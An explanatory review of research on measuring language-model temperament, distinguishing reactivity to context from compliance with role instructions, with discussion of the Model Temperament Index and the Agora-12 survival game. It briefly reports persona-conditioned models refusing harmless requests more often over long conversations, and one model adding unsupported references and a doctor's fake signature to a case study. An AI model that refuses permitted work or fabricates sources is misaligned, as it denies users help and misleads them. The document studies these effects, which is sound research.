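# Separating instruction-following from behavioural sensitivity when measuring AI model temperament

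## Temperament, reactivity and compliance in language models

A language model's reply depends on more than the question it is asked. Suppose a manager types, "How can an employer of 400 people reduce staff turnover?" Most models will offer advice about pay, supervisors and career paths. If the manager puts a remark before the question, "This comes from a hospital", or an instruction, "Act as a hospital director", the answer will probably change even though the question's wording stays the same. It is likely to mention night shifts and burnt-out nurses, and its tone may change too.

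Some researchers want to describe a model's temperament, meaning its stable behavioural tendencies as distinct from what it is able to do. For them the changed answer is evidence, but of what? It might show reactivity, which is how much a model's output changes when its circumstances change and the task stays the same. Or it might show compliance, which is how far a model does what it is told when that differs from what it would do by default. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, the paper that introduces a set of behavioural tests called the Model Temperament Index, treats these as two separate tendencies. (A question much like the manager's appears there as an example of rewording. The hospital versions are only illustrations.)

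A role instruction is a prompt that tells the model who to be or how to behave, such as "Act as a hospital director", whereas a context change, such as "This comes from a hospital", only alters the stated situation. Jeong makes the same distinction between mentioning a hospital setting and ordering the model to act as a doctor.

The plain question and either hospital version form a matched pair, which is two prompts that pose the same task and differ in one chosen respect. If everything else stays fixed, any difference between the answers must come from that change or from chance. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, varies only the opening instruction and keeps the task, the rule about answer format and the closing cue the same. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses the same method for dialect, changing where possible only the few grammatical features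 that signal it and keeping the keywords and intent of the request.

### Why a role instruction is a confound

A matched pair controls for differences outside the chosen change, but it cannot separate two causes that the change itself introduces, as a role instruction does. "Act as a hospital director" mentions a hospital, as the remark does, but it also gives an order. The order is a confound, a second cause that changes along with the one under study, so researchers cannot attribute the effect to either. A large shift in the answer may mean that the model follows instructions closely, that it reacts strongly to context, or both.

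Suppose model A follows instructions well but reacts little to incidental context, while model B follows instructions poorly but reacts strongly to context. When a prompt merely mentions a hospital, A gives nearly the same advice as it would without the mention, perhaps replacing "customers" with "patients". When the prompt tells A to act as a hospital director, it writes in the first person about its board and its nursing rosters. B keeps writing as an assistant whatever role the prompt assigns, but the word "hospital" is enough to turn its whole answer towards wards, rosters and burnout. An experimenter then scores how far each answer has moved from the model's answer to a prompt without the hospital, for example by counting the keywords they share. Under the role instruction, A and B could get the same score, so an experimenter who used only that prompt would wrongly conclude that A is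 as reactive as B. The passing mention distinguishes them, because A's answer hardly changes while B's changes about as much as it did under the role instruction.

Subtracting the shift under the remark from the shift under the order measures compliance only if the two effects add up. They would not if, for example, a model made no use of the setting until an order made it relevant, which might happen. A measure of distance also leaves out direction, so two answers can be equally far from the plain one and have little in common with each other.

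Role instructions in ordinary use also change how models interpret a task and what they prioritise, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which compares the same tasks with and without a role. The paper also finds that models follow explicit constraints less strictly when given a role, so obeying one instruction can reduce compliance with another.

The line between a role instruction and a context change can also be unclear. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), an experiment on how models write software, used short biographies of invented people as prompts, including one of a research librarian called Linnea. The biographies contained no imperatives, but the experiment tested whether the model would infer how such a person would behave and act accordingly. A role instruction is meant to produce the same behaviour, so grammar alone does not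 determine whether these prompts are role instructions or context changes.

The context change is also open to objection. Hospitals and software firms have different turnover problems, and a consultant who ignored the difference would give poor advice. Part of the shift after "This comes from a hospital" may therefore be a good response to a slightly different task. The definition of reactivity requires the task to stay the same, and it is debatable whether it does with a question this open. A question whose right answer does not depend on the setting would make a cleaner comparison. Because a shift can be appropriate to the setting, its size does not show whether a model's answers are good or bad, and Jeong treats both high and low reactivity as legitimate dispositions, each with its uses.

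A shift that remains after the experimenter has removed every instruction can be called genuine only in the sense that no instruction produced it. Calling it genuine does not imply that the model feels or experiences anything. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the internal activity of a small Google model as it answers in its own voice or an assigned one, attaches the same caveat to its findings. Even this limited claim can be wrong, because the context may imply a request that the model infers although no instruction states it.

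### Settings that change what a test measures

A system prompt is text that a service's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Role instructions often appear there. Jeong separates a model's "Core", its architecture and trained weights, from a "Shell", which includes the system prompt, tools, conversation history and similar settings, and counts the same Core in a new Shell as a different agent. On that view, a temperament profile describes a model in a particular set-up. A profile measured with a default system prompt may not hold for the same model after a hospital replaces that prompt with its own.

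A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Given the turnover question, it may well continue with four more questions, as if writing the rest of a survey. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. According to *Many Are My Names*, this later training enables a model to respond as one coherent speaker, whether as the default assistant or an assigned character. Compliance is therefore hard to measure in a base model, which may fail to follow a prompt without refusing in any useful sense.

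Sampling temperature, which is distinct from temperament, controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, but at higher settings the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run. The noise floor is how much the answers differ when an experimenter repeats the same prompt, and a difference between two prompts means little unless it exceeds the noise floor. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six models a standard personality questionnaire at several temperatures and found that neuroticism and extraversion scores were sensitive to the setting.

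### Temperament in psychology, and the case for borrowing the word

Psychologists developed the idea of temperament largely by watching children. Paulus, Möhler and colleagues (2022) recount in *Preschool Temperament as a Factor of Risk and Protection* that Alexander Thomas and Stella Chess equated temperament with behavioural style, meaning how a child behaves rather than what the child does. Thomas and Chess described three types of child, easy, difficult and slow to warm up, based on a long-running study. According to *Classifying Temperament*, a teaching module from I-LABS at the University of Washington, only 65% of the children fitted one of these types.

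Mary Rothbart and her colleagues replaced the types with continuous dimensions. In *Becoming Who We Are*, Rothbart (2011) defines temperament as constitutionally based differences between individuals in reactivity and self-regulation. She uses reactivity to mean how easily something arouses a person's emotions, movement and attention. Researchers can measure it by how quickly the reaction starts, how strong it gets and how long recovery takes. Self-regulation covers the processes that strengthen or dampen those reactions. MacNeill and Perez-Edgar (2020) describe the two dimensions as orthogonal in Rothbart's model, meaning that a child's level of one does not predict the child's level of the other.

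Rothbart also points out that such tendencies show only under the right conditions. A fearful child is not afraid all day, but becomes frightened more quickly and more intensely than other children when something new or sudden happens. This is the reasoning behind testing a model with matched pairs, since an observer can learn how the model reacts to change only by changing the circumstances.

Reactivity applies fairly directly to models if it refers only to the size of a response and not to emotion. Compliance has no equally clear counterpart in psychology. The closest is effortful control, a child's ability to suppress a dominant response and produce another, which resembles a model departing from its default. But effortful control is a form of self-regulation, whereas a compliant model departs from its default because someone instructed it to.

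According to Rothbart's history of the field, Soviet researchers who followed Ivan Pavlov tried to measure general properties of the nervous system, such as the strength of its excitation, but found that their results depended heavily on which stimuli and responses they used. They eventually gave up the project and studied behavioural traits instead. A single reactivity score for a language model could have the same problem, because a model's behaviour may change with the setting but not with the phrasing.

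Rothbart treats temperament as the part of personality that is present in infancy and shared with other animals. It includes fear but not arrogance, which requires the thought that one is better than others. Jeong uses this distinction to argue that "temperament" suits models better than "personality", because models have no childhood in which a personality could develop, their tendencies are in place once training ends, and their architecture and weights can stand in for a biological constitution.

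The analogy with temperament fits a finished model reasonably well, but it fits the model's training less well. Instruction tuning teaches a model how to behave towards people. In a child, this would count as social learning and therefore as part of personality, but Jeong places its results in the Core. The term "temperament" is therefore used for convenience and isn't a finding about what models are.

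Others keep the term "personality" but narrow its meaning. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses it only for patterns of questionnaire answers and denies that it implies enduring traits. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) refers to personality-like impressions, and reports that the same personality description came across differently when the assigned role changed. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) keep the older idea that one trait can appear as different behaviours. An agreeable person, for example, may offer comfort in one situation and a compromise in another. By that standard, a model's wording can change between an office and a hospital without a change in its tendencies.

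A more practical reason to be wary of personality scores is response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality inventory in which agreement with some items indicates a trait ("I worry about things") and agreement with others indicates its opposite ("I keep my cool"). An anxious respondent will agree with the worry items and disagree with the calm ones, while a respondent biased towards high numbers will agree with both. Half the difference between the two averages measures the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint of the scale, measures the bias. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything therefore scores at the midpoint for anxiety, with a bias of one point. Five of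 the 56 models gave the same answer to every item. Across all the models, this bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people in a sample of 20,993.

Most of the apparent differences in character between those models came from a tendency to give high or low answers. Calling the trait temperament would not have fixed this, and switching from questionnaires to behavioural tasks would not have been enough on its own. Meyer and colleagues also had models choose between lotteries. In these tasks, a model that tends to choose whichever option is labelled "B" can appear to prefer risk unless the risky option sometimes has the other label.

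### Why the distinction matters in use

Jeong's earlier framework paper, *Model Medicine* (2026), points out that two models with identical scores on ordinary benchmarks may differ in how much they react to variation in their input and in how rigidly they follow instructions. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's underlying tendencies are hard to separate from its capabilities and its instructions.

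When a deployed model's behaviour shifts, the right fix depends on the cause. Suppose a hospital's staff assistant gives different advice on different wards. If the model is obedient and each ward has written its own role instruction, the hospital can replace these instructions with a single better one and expect the answers to become consistent. If the model is reactive, its answers may keep shifting with cues that nobody wrote as instructions, and the hospital cannot remove those because its staff supply them without noticing. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), for example, tentative, collective phrasing such as "Maybe we could draft an email together?" had large and consistent effects on what models wrote, while the name in the sign-off had hardly any. Which cues matter seems to depend on the task and the measure. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), names in the prompt and,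 above all, machine-written conversation histories moved results furthest from the baseline.

Rewriting an instruction may not fix a model's behaviour, even if the model is obedient. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicts between an operator's instruction and instructions from other sources, such as a user's request or a file the model had read. Each conflict was run twice, once as bare instructions and once inside realistic documents. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction in about 76 to 85% of the bare cases but only 46 to 70% of the realistic ones. The documents were also longer and sometimes mentioned other approvals, so realism may not fully explain the drop. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, compliance with the operator was clearly lower in the realistic cases in 5 of 14 configurations and higher in 3, all of them with step-by-step reasoning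 switched on. A hospital that rewrites its system prompt would benefit from testing it on the kind of text its wards send.

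## What an explicit role instruction does to test scores and to ordinary work

### Questionnaires answered in an assigned personality

A role instruction can move a language model from one end of a personality scale to the other. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) studied how people respond to assistants with different characters. To check that their prompts worked, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-chat-latest fill in the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire covering five broad traits. Extroversion scores run from 1 to 5. The model scored 5.00 in all ten runs when prompted to be extroverted, and averaged 1.27 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34, when prompted to be introverted.

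Eder and colleagues report the size of this effect as d = 15.44. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Here the averages differ by 3.73 points and the pooled spread (the square root of the mean of the two squared standard deviations) is 0.24, which gives 15.5 and matches the published figure to within rounding. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, but when they compare groups of people, the spread comes from differences between people, whereas here it comes from one model's repeated answers. With a spread of 0.7 points, which would be plausible in a group of people, the same gap would give a d of about 5. The gap itself is easier to interpret, since it covers 93% of the four points available.

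The prompt nearly supplied the answers, because some of its keywords came from the questionnaire's own extroversion scale. If a coach tells a job applicant to be talkative and the applicant then ticks "talkative" on a form, the tick is mainly evidence of the coaching. The lack of variation also suggests that the model was following the instruction. Even a very sociable person disagrees with an occasional item on an extroversion scale, but an order to be extroverted applies to every item equally.

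The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found can't explain the 5.00. Half of the BFI-2's extroversion items describe an introvert, and the scoring flips the answers to those items, so a model that always picked 5 would average 3. To reach 5.00, it has to agree fully with every extroverted item and disagree fully with every introverted one. Balanced wording therefore prevents a model that ignores the questions from getting an extreme score, but a model that follows its prompt perfectly can still get one and look like a respondent with an unusually strong and consistent trait.

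Some of the effect went beyond following the instruction literally. The personality keywords concerned only extroversion, yet the extroverted version also scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness and lower on negative emotionality, as extroverted people tend to. The model seems to have inferred the rest of a character from one trait. The check compared two instructed versions with each other, so it's hard to tell how far either moved from the model's default. The introverted version scored slightly above the minimum for extroversion, which might mean the default is extroverted, but only a run without a role could confirm that.

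The instruction also changed how the model talked. Eder and colleagues simulated 50 conversations and asked another model to classify the assistant in each as extroverted or introverted. It was right about 47. This is better evidence than the questionnaire, although the prompt had also listed linguistic habits typical of each type, and the judge may have recognised those. Then 1,000 people in the UK each chatted with one version for a few minutes. They rated the extroverted version as warmer, at 3.42 against 3.03 on a five-point scale, but their ratings of competence and trust did not differ significantly. Warmth isn't the same as extroversion, but the gap that people noticed was about a tenth of the gap on the questionnaire.

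*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on repeated tests, on reworded items and in role-play. The models' scores fluctuated more than people's from one test to the next and shifted more with the wording. Stable scores are normally a sign that a questionnaire has measured a trait, but Eder's ten identical scores show that an instruction can also produce them. In role-play, the traits displayed depended significantly on the model's parameters, so an assigned role may not erase the differences between models. Those differences need not reflect temperament, since some models may just be better at playing roles.

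### Scores taken without any role

Even without a role instruction, a model's test scores may not measure a trait. Meyer and colleagues assigned no role, presented each personality item in a fresh conversation and set the sampling temperature to zero. They used a correlation to estimate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models. In people, average answers to items that indicate a trait correlate negatively with average answers to items that indicate its opposite, at between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Across the 56 models the correlation was positive, at between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with its opposite.

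If ρ is this correlation, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which ranges from zero at a correlation of −1 to 100% at +1. The conclusion hardly changes when the five models that gave the same answer to everything are excluded. The correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, which gives a bias share of 78 to 87%.

The models' biases were large in absolute terms, not just as a share of the differences between models. On an index covering personality and risk questionnaires as well as choice tasks, the average human profile had a bias of 0.09, compared with 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. The share alone could mislead if developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable and calm, because even a modest bias would then account for most of the small differences between them. But the models clustered near the midpoint on every trait rather than sharing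 a strongly agreeable or calm profile. The concern has more force for proprietary models, whose bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was no greater than the median person's, and there were only ten of them.

Researchers usually check whether a respondent's answers to different items on a questionnaire are consistent, but this would not reveal the problem. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers were consistent when all the items were worded in the same direction and hardly consistent at all when half were reversed. The correlation between the share of reversed items and consistency was −0.95, against −0.41 for people. On questionnaires with no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good to excellent. A researcher could therefore make a model appear to have a different character, with apparently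 reliable scores, by choosing different items.

Other papers draw a more favourable conclusion. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, but leaves checking them against behaviour to later work. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), models answered questionnaires repeatedly and in several languages. Their answers contained stable information specific to each model, though it was weaker across languages than within one. These findings are compatible with the 56-model study by Meyer and colleagues, which found that response bias is itself stable within a model. A repeatable profile can therefore identify a model without measuring the trait named on the questionnaire.

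A stable habit of giving high answers arguably fits the definition of temperament as a stable behavioural tendency, but it would be a narrow one. The bias was most consistent within a single questionnaire and less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. A model's preference for the number 4 is little help in predicting whether it will take risks with a patient's medication. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have no stable dispositions or whether questionnaires written for people fail to find them.

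### The same task with and without a role

In ordinary work, a role instruction can make a model's answer more expert but less faithful to the user's other instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* used real conversations in which a user had assigned a role. The researchers made two versions of each request that differed only in the role phrase, such as "as a data scientist". They added the same one to three rules to both versions, each of which a program could check, such as a word count or a ban on commas, and eight models answered both.

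The models followed all the rules in 75 to 89% of cases without a role, but in only 52 to 60% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell the least, by 17 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, by 30 points. But Llama had started near the top and, with a role, still followed all the rules more often than six of the other seven models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to which model is most compliant.

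Expert depth is a score from 1 to 5 for reasoning that goes beyond generic advice. With an explicit role instruction, it rose by nearly a full point in the four Qwen models, by about half a point in Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.4 in GPT-5.4. It did not change significantly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama. A Qwen model did the scoring, and three human annotators largely agreed with it on this measure. But when other models rescored 200 of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 found a gain of only 0.05 where the Qwen judge had found 0.35. Part of the gain was also associated with longer answers. In the Qwen family, whose answers lengthened most, adjusting for length cut the gain from 0.97 to 0.36. The improvement in expertise is real for some models, but it is harder to measure than the decline in instruction-following, which could be scored without a judge.

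In one example of this loss, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text and prohibited commas in the reply. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern, which complied. Given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and explanation that together contained four commas. It also pointed out that the pattern had no commas, as the user had requested. The model applied the rule only to the pattern and wrote the explanation as an analyst might.

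This looks like competition between the role and the rule, and the wider pattern of failures supports that reading. Rules about the body of an answer, such as required keywords, forbidden words and length, suffered most. Rules about titles and section labels, which leave the model free to write the body as its role suggests, held up better. Longer answers offer more chances to break a rule, but length explains very little of the drop. In an analysis of about 33,000 individual rule checks, the odds ratio for the role was 0.124 before adjusting for length and 0.127 after. (An odds ratio below 1 means that a role made obedience less likely. The average success rates for whole prompts imply a milder ratio of about 0.29, so the size of the effect depends on how one calculates it.)

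If competition were the whole explanation, the models that played their roles most fully would have broken the most rules. The published scores for how well each model played its role roughly fit this for seven of the eight models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68 and 70 out of 100 and lost 20 and 17 points of obedience, while Gemini 3 Flash and the largest Qwen model scored 76 and 80 and lost 29 points each. That pattern is only suggestive, because four of the eight models are from the Qwen family and a Qwen model gave the scores. Llama is the exception, with by far the lowest role score, 47, and the largest loss of obedience. Its result suggests that a role can disrupt rule-following even in a model that barely adopts it.

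The paired design also does not remove the confound from the hospital example. "As a cardiologist" both assigns a role and introduces a medical setting, and either could lead the model to depart from the rules. The analyst's reply followed one instruction and broke another, so giving it a single compliance score would require deciding which instruction counts.

### Roles in long conversations

Role instructions also wear off over long conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or an itinerary. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from start to end, and asked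 the model the same test questions at each point. They also ran every conversation without a character for comparison.

The models gradually stopped sounding like their characters, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. In a personality interview, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model without a role. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished answers with a role from answers without one had fallen by 41%. Even the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of the context window, so the models were not running out of room. Larger models stayed in character better, but they drifted too.

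This drift back is fairly good evidence that a model has a default behaviour, which a role hides but does not replace. If the model had simply become confused, nothing would have brought its answers back close to the ones it gives without a role. The default is not fixed, however, since answers given without a role also got worse in later rounds of the conversations about ordinary tasks. A temperament score taken under a role depends partly on how long ago the model received the instruction.

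The same experiment also tests whether a role competes with other instructions. Models with a character generally followed other instructions less well than models without one, so if the role was getting in the way, they should have improved as it faded. They did improve on general requests in the interview conversations, but a judge model scored those answers, and it agreed with a human rater only slightly more often than chance would predict, partly because many pairs of answers were equally good. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no comparable recovery on IFBench, where a program checks whether answers meet precise constraints. These results show more clearly that having a role weakens instruction-following than why it does.

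### When obedience is the aim

Confounding is not a problem for researchers who want to steer a model or simulate a person, because they need the model to obey. Eder and colleagues wanted two assistants that differed clearly in character, and scores of 5.00 and 1.27 showed that the prompts had worked. They did not claim to have discovered how extroverted the model was. Similarly, a teacher who wants a tutor that asks questions instead of giving answers has no reason to care whether the model does this naturally. A hospital that always runs its assistant in a particular role could sensibly test it in that role, provided it treats the result as a description of that set-up.

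The reply doesn't help someone who wants to use the same scores to compare the models' own tendencies. Ranking models by how extroverted they are when told to be extroverted would mostly measure their obedience and acting ability.

Even when a role is used only as a tool, a questionnaire at the start of a conversation isn't enough to check it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that a tutor told to teach by questioning might slip back into giving direct answers, which would defeat the purpose even if they were all correct. Roles can also change what a model agrees to do. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* describes an extreme case in which a model with no role refused to write a medical case study. As a "Medical Researcher" it wrote a detailed one, and later in the conversation added unsupported references and the signature of a doctor at a named hospital. In the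 long conversations, models with a character were at first more likely than models without one to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless requests. Their handling of harmful requests moved back towards the default as the character faded, but in the interview conversations they refused harmless requests more and more often.

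## How the Model Temperament Index keeps role instructions out of its reactivity test

Jeong's Model Temperament Index (MTI) gives the model no role to play in its reactivity test. The earlier survival game, Agora-12, assigned roles, which is partly why its results are difficult to interpret.

### Agora-12 and its three indices

In each run of the game, twelve AI agents start with 100 units of energy and try to last 50 turns. An agent can trade, speak, rest or move between a market, a plaza and some alleys. Now and then a drought, famine or plague strikes. The project's web page, *Agora-12*, reports 60 runs, some in English and some in Korean, with four models: Mistral 7B, LG's EXAONE 3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

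In *Model Medicine*, the March 2026 paper that analyses the game, Jeong calls a model's trained weights the Core and compares them to DNA. He divides the Shell around the Core into layers. The Hardware Shell is the machinery the model runs on. The Hard Shell is its explicit instructions, including any persona, and the Soft Shell is its surroundings, such as an agent's starting position, its tools and the conversation so far. "Act as a hospital director" would change the Hard Shell, while "This comes from a hospital" would change the Soft Shell. These terms therefore distinguish a role instruction from a context change, but the three indices Jeong calculated from the game tend to blur that distinction.

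| Model | Core Plasticity | Shell Permeability | Persona Sensitivity | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.057 | 0.619 | 950 | 36.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.004 | 0.781 | 17.65 | 45.0% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.009 | 0.553 | 6.00 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.002 | 0.601 | 1.66 | 72.5% |

The Core Plasticity Index measures how much a model's mix of actions differs between conditions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and, when measured in bits, 1 if they have no action in common. A low score can still reflect a sizeable difference. Mistral's 0.057 is about what a model with only two possible actions would get if it traded on 50% of its turns in one condition and 77% in the other. Haiku's 0.002 would correspond to roughly 50% and 55%.

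The project page labels this index "language sensitivity", so the conditions were apparently English and Korean. But the project's analysts, who are instances of Claude and Gemini, later found that the English prompts contained more advice on how to survive. A model that played differently in English may have been following that advice, so an index meant to measure reactivity may have partly measured compliance. The same flaw affects the main statistical result in *Model Medicine*, that language affected some models' survival more than others' (an interaction between model and language, p = 0.039). The models may have differed in how they reacted to Korean, or some may have made better use of the extra advice.

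The Shell Permeability Index is meant to measure instruction-following as the share of a model's valid actions that its instructions direct. Flash scored highest, although 37.5% of its turns were idle. If idle turns don't count as valid, as the definition suggests, including them would cut its score from 0.781 to about 0.49. The index also has no baseline, so a merchant that trades because of its prompt gets the same credit as an agent that would have traded anyway, although only the merchant has shown compliance.

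### Was Mistral sensitive or obedient?

Only the Persona Sensitivity Index depends directly on roles. *The Shuffle Experiment* (2026), a log entry from the project, describes a round in which the researchers swapped personas while controlling for starting position. Mistral's survival rate was 95% as a "Citizen" and 15% as a "Merchant".

Controlling for position was essential. According to *agora12 game map*, 49.5% of agents that started in the market survived, but only 6.9% of those that started in the plaza. Citizens had earlier survived far more often than "Influencers", by 75% to 5%, but that comparison mixed up personas with places. (*Model Medicine* states that starting position explained up to 49.5% of the variation in behaviour. Since that is also the market's survival rate, one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.)

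Even with position controlled for, the swing from 95% to 15% has two possible causes. The Merchant prompt read, "You are a Merchant. Trade to survive." *Shell-Core Alignment*, a chart from the same project, labels this persona "directive" and the Citizen "neutral". Changing a Citizen into a Merchant gave the agent both a new occupation and an order to trade. Mistral's deaths could have resulted from obedience, if it followed the order when resting or moving would have been wiser, or from sensitivity, if it ignored the order but the idea of being a merchant changed how it played.

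Survival rates can't distinguish these cases, because an agent can starve while trading as instructed or while doing something else. A count of trades under each persona would help, especially on turns when trading was a poor choice. The project page reports how often agents with less than 20 energy traded, but it groups the figures by model rather than by persona.

The Shell Permeability scores offer a little evidence that Mistral's swing wasn't just obedience. If the swing came from following instructions unusually closely, Mistral should have scored well above the other models on that index. But it scored 0.619, hardly more than the 0.601 of Haiku, the model least affected by its persona. The evidence is weak because the index also counts actions that the prompt didn't cause.

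The project's interpretations of the swing differ. *Model Medicine* treats it as part of a highly reactive temperament. *Extreme Persona Sensitivity* (2026), a case report on Mistral, warns that a model this permeable will follow any instruction, including harmful ones, which is a claim about compliance. Jeong also concedes in *Model Medicine* that high survival could come from compliance, resilience or a lucky match between a model and its persona. Because the prompts changed the role and the orders together, the experiment gives no good reason to choose one explanation over the others.

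EXAONE's survival rate in the chart also dropped, from 55% as a Citizen to 20% as a Merchant. That 35-point drop is less than half of Mistral's but still large, even though *The Shuffle Experiment* reports that EXAONE "barely moved".

*Model Medicine* defines the index as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates across personas. Two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points, so Mistral's score of 950 must come from another formula. EXAONE's score of 6.00 doesn't match its 35-point drop either.

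A ratio would fit better. If Mistral had no survivors under its worst persona, and someone added 0.1 to the worst rate to avoid dividing by zero, its best rate of 95% would give 95 / 0.1, or 950. The same formula would produce Flash's 17.65 from rates of 90% and 5%, and Haiku's 1.66 from rates of 100% and 60%. This is guesswork, since the rates are hypothetical and no pair of multiples of five gives EXAONE's 6.00. If it is right, the 950 is large mainly because of the choice of 0.1, and adding 1 would have given 95.

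EXAONE's figure is also inconsistent, at about 150 in the case report and 6.00 on the project page. The 950 is best read as a sign that Mistral did very badly under at least one persona, not as a measure of how many times more sensitive it is than another model.

### From "Act as a doctor" to a hospital and a boardroom

The early plan for the MTI in *Model Medicine* included role assignment among the changes that would reveal a model's reactivity. Jeong had removed it by the time he published the full test in April. The April paper traces reactivity back to Core Plasticity and compliance back to Shell Permeability, while Persona Sensitivity has no successor.

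The reactivity test uses matched pairs and changes the conditions in four ways, the simplest of which is rewording the question. In the paper's example, the first question is what the most effective strategies are for reducing employee turnover in a mid-sized company, and the second is how a medium-sized organisation might best keep its staff from leaving. Even this change may not be entirely neutral, because "strategies" invites a list, while "how might" could lead a model to write a few paragraphs of advice.

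Another manipulation, which Jeong calls contextual persona, changes the setting. One version of the question mentions a hospital and the other a boardroom, but neither tells the model to "Act as a doctor". Jeong reasons that a model that changes its behaviour because it was told to play a role is following instructions, not responding to its environment. Without a role instruction, an obedient but unreactive model, such as the invented model A, should get a low reactivity score.

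Using two settings, rather than a hospital and no setting, also means that both prompts contain an extra piece of information, so the difference between the answers shouldn't reflect just the presence of an extra phrase. A remaining weakness is that a boardroom may suggest busy executives who want a short answer. If the model shortens its reply for them, it is arguably acting on an implied request.

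The remaining manipulations change how the prompt describes an outcome and whether anyone is watching. For framing, Jeong compares a gain with an equivalent loss. In an invented example, one prompt says a plan keeps 90 of every 100 nurses and the other says it loses 10. For social context, he compares situations with and without an observer. An observer is part of the surroundings, but telling a model that someone is watching may also hint that it should behave well. Leaving out role instructions therefore helps most with the setting comparison, which is only one of the four.

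Jeong tested each model with its default system prompt and no custom instructions, a set-up he calls a minimal Shell. A default system prompt can still assign the model a role, such as a helpful assistant. Because the same prompt precedes both versions of a question, it can't alone explain a difference between the model's answers. But it could affect how sensitive the model is to the setting, and default prompts differ between models. The test therefore compares models as their developers or distributors supply them, which is useful to someone choosing between them but doesn't completely isolate the effect of the weights.

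### How two answers become a reactivity score

The most easily checked measure is the length delta, which takes the difference between the lengths of two answers and divides it by the longer one:

length delta = |length A − length B| / max(length A, length B)

Suppose a model writes 300 words for the hospital and 240 for the boardroom. Dividing the 60-word difference by 300 gives a length delta of 0.20. Jeong provisionally calls a model "Anchored" if its reactivity is below 0.20, "Fluid" if it is above 0.30, and mixed if it is in between. This model would be just inside the mixed range. If its boardroom answer had been 200 words long, the delta would have been 0.33 and the model would have been Fluid.

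Where a question has more than two versions, Jeong averages the deltas over all the pairs, so that he doesn't have to choose one version as the baseline. The choice of baseline can change the classification. Suppose a third version of the question in the invented example gets a 200-word answer. The three pairs have deltas of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.17, which average 0.23, so the model counts as mixed. If the experimenter had used the 240-word answer as the baseline and compared only the other two with it, the average would have been 0.18, and the same model would have counted as Anchored.

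Length is a crude guide to an answer's content. A model could advise a hospital to hire more nurses and a boardroom to cut bonuses in the same number of words, and its length delta would be zero even though the advice differed. A model that gave the same three recommendations both times, but added a polite introduction to one answer, would appear reactive.

The keyword delta is meant to measure how much two answers differ in content. It is based on the number of keywords they share divided by the total number of keywords, and more overlap gives a lower delta. The paper doesn't specify how to count the total. If two answers have ten distinct keywords each and share eight, the delta is 0.33 when the total includes every distinct keyword across both answers (12), but 0.20 when it includes only one answer's keywords (10).

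A keyword count can also make a model look reactive when it is only echoing the question. If a question changes "employees" to "staff", a model may give the same advice but repeat whichever word it was given, so some of the keywords differ. This would matter less if the scoring program looked for a fixed list of ideas, and another passage in the paper does describe the method as counting keyword "hits". Without the program, it is hard to know which description is accurate.

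Jeong also asks each model to rate how similar its own answers are on a scale from 1, completely different, to 7, identical. He then reverses the scale and converts it to run from 0 to 1, so a rating of 7 becomes 0 and 5 becomes about 0.33. This is in tension with the test's first principle, which is to measure behaviour and not self-report. Jeong acknowledges the tension but defends the ratings by reporting that they correlated at 0.971 with changes in the accuracy of the models' answers. However, the scoring rules for reactivity contain no measure of accuracy, and a question about staff turnover has no correct answer from which to calculate one.

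The ratings may also make the reactivity score depend on compliance again. Asking a model to compare two texts and reply with a number from 1 to 7 is an instruction, and a model that follows instructions badly may reply with a number that means little. The bias towards high or low numbers that Meyer and colleagues found would also distort the score. A model biased towards high numbers would rate its answers as similar whatever they contained, and so appear to be Anchored.

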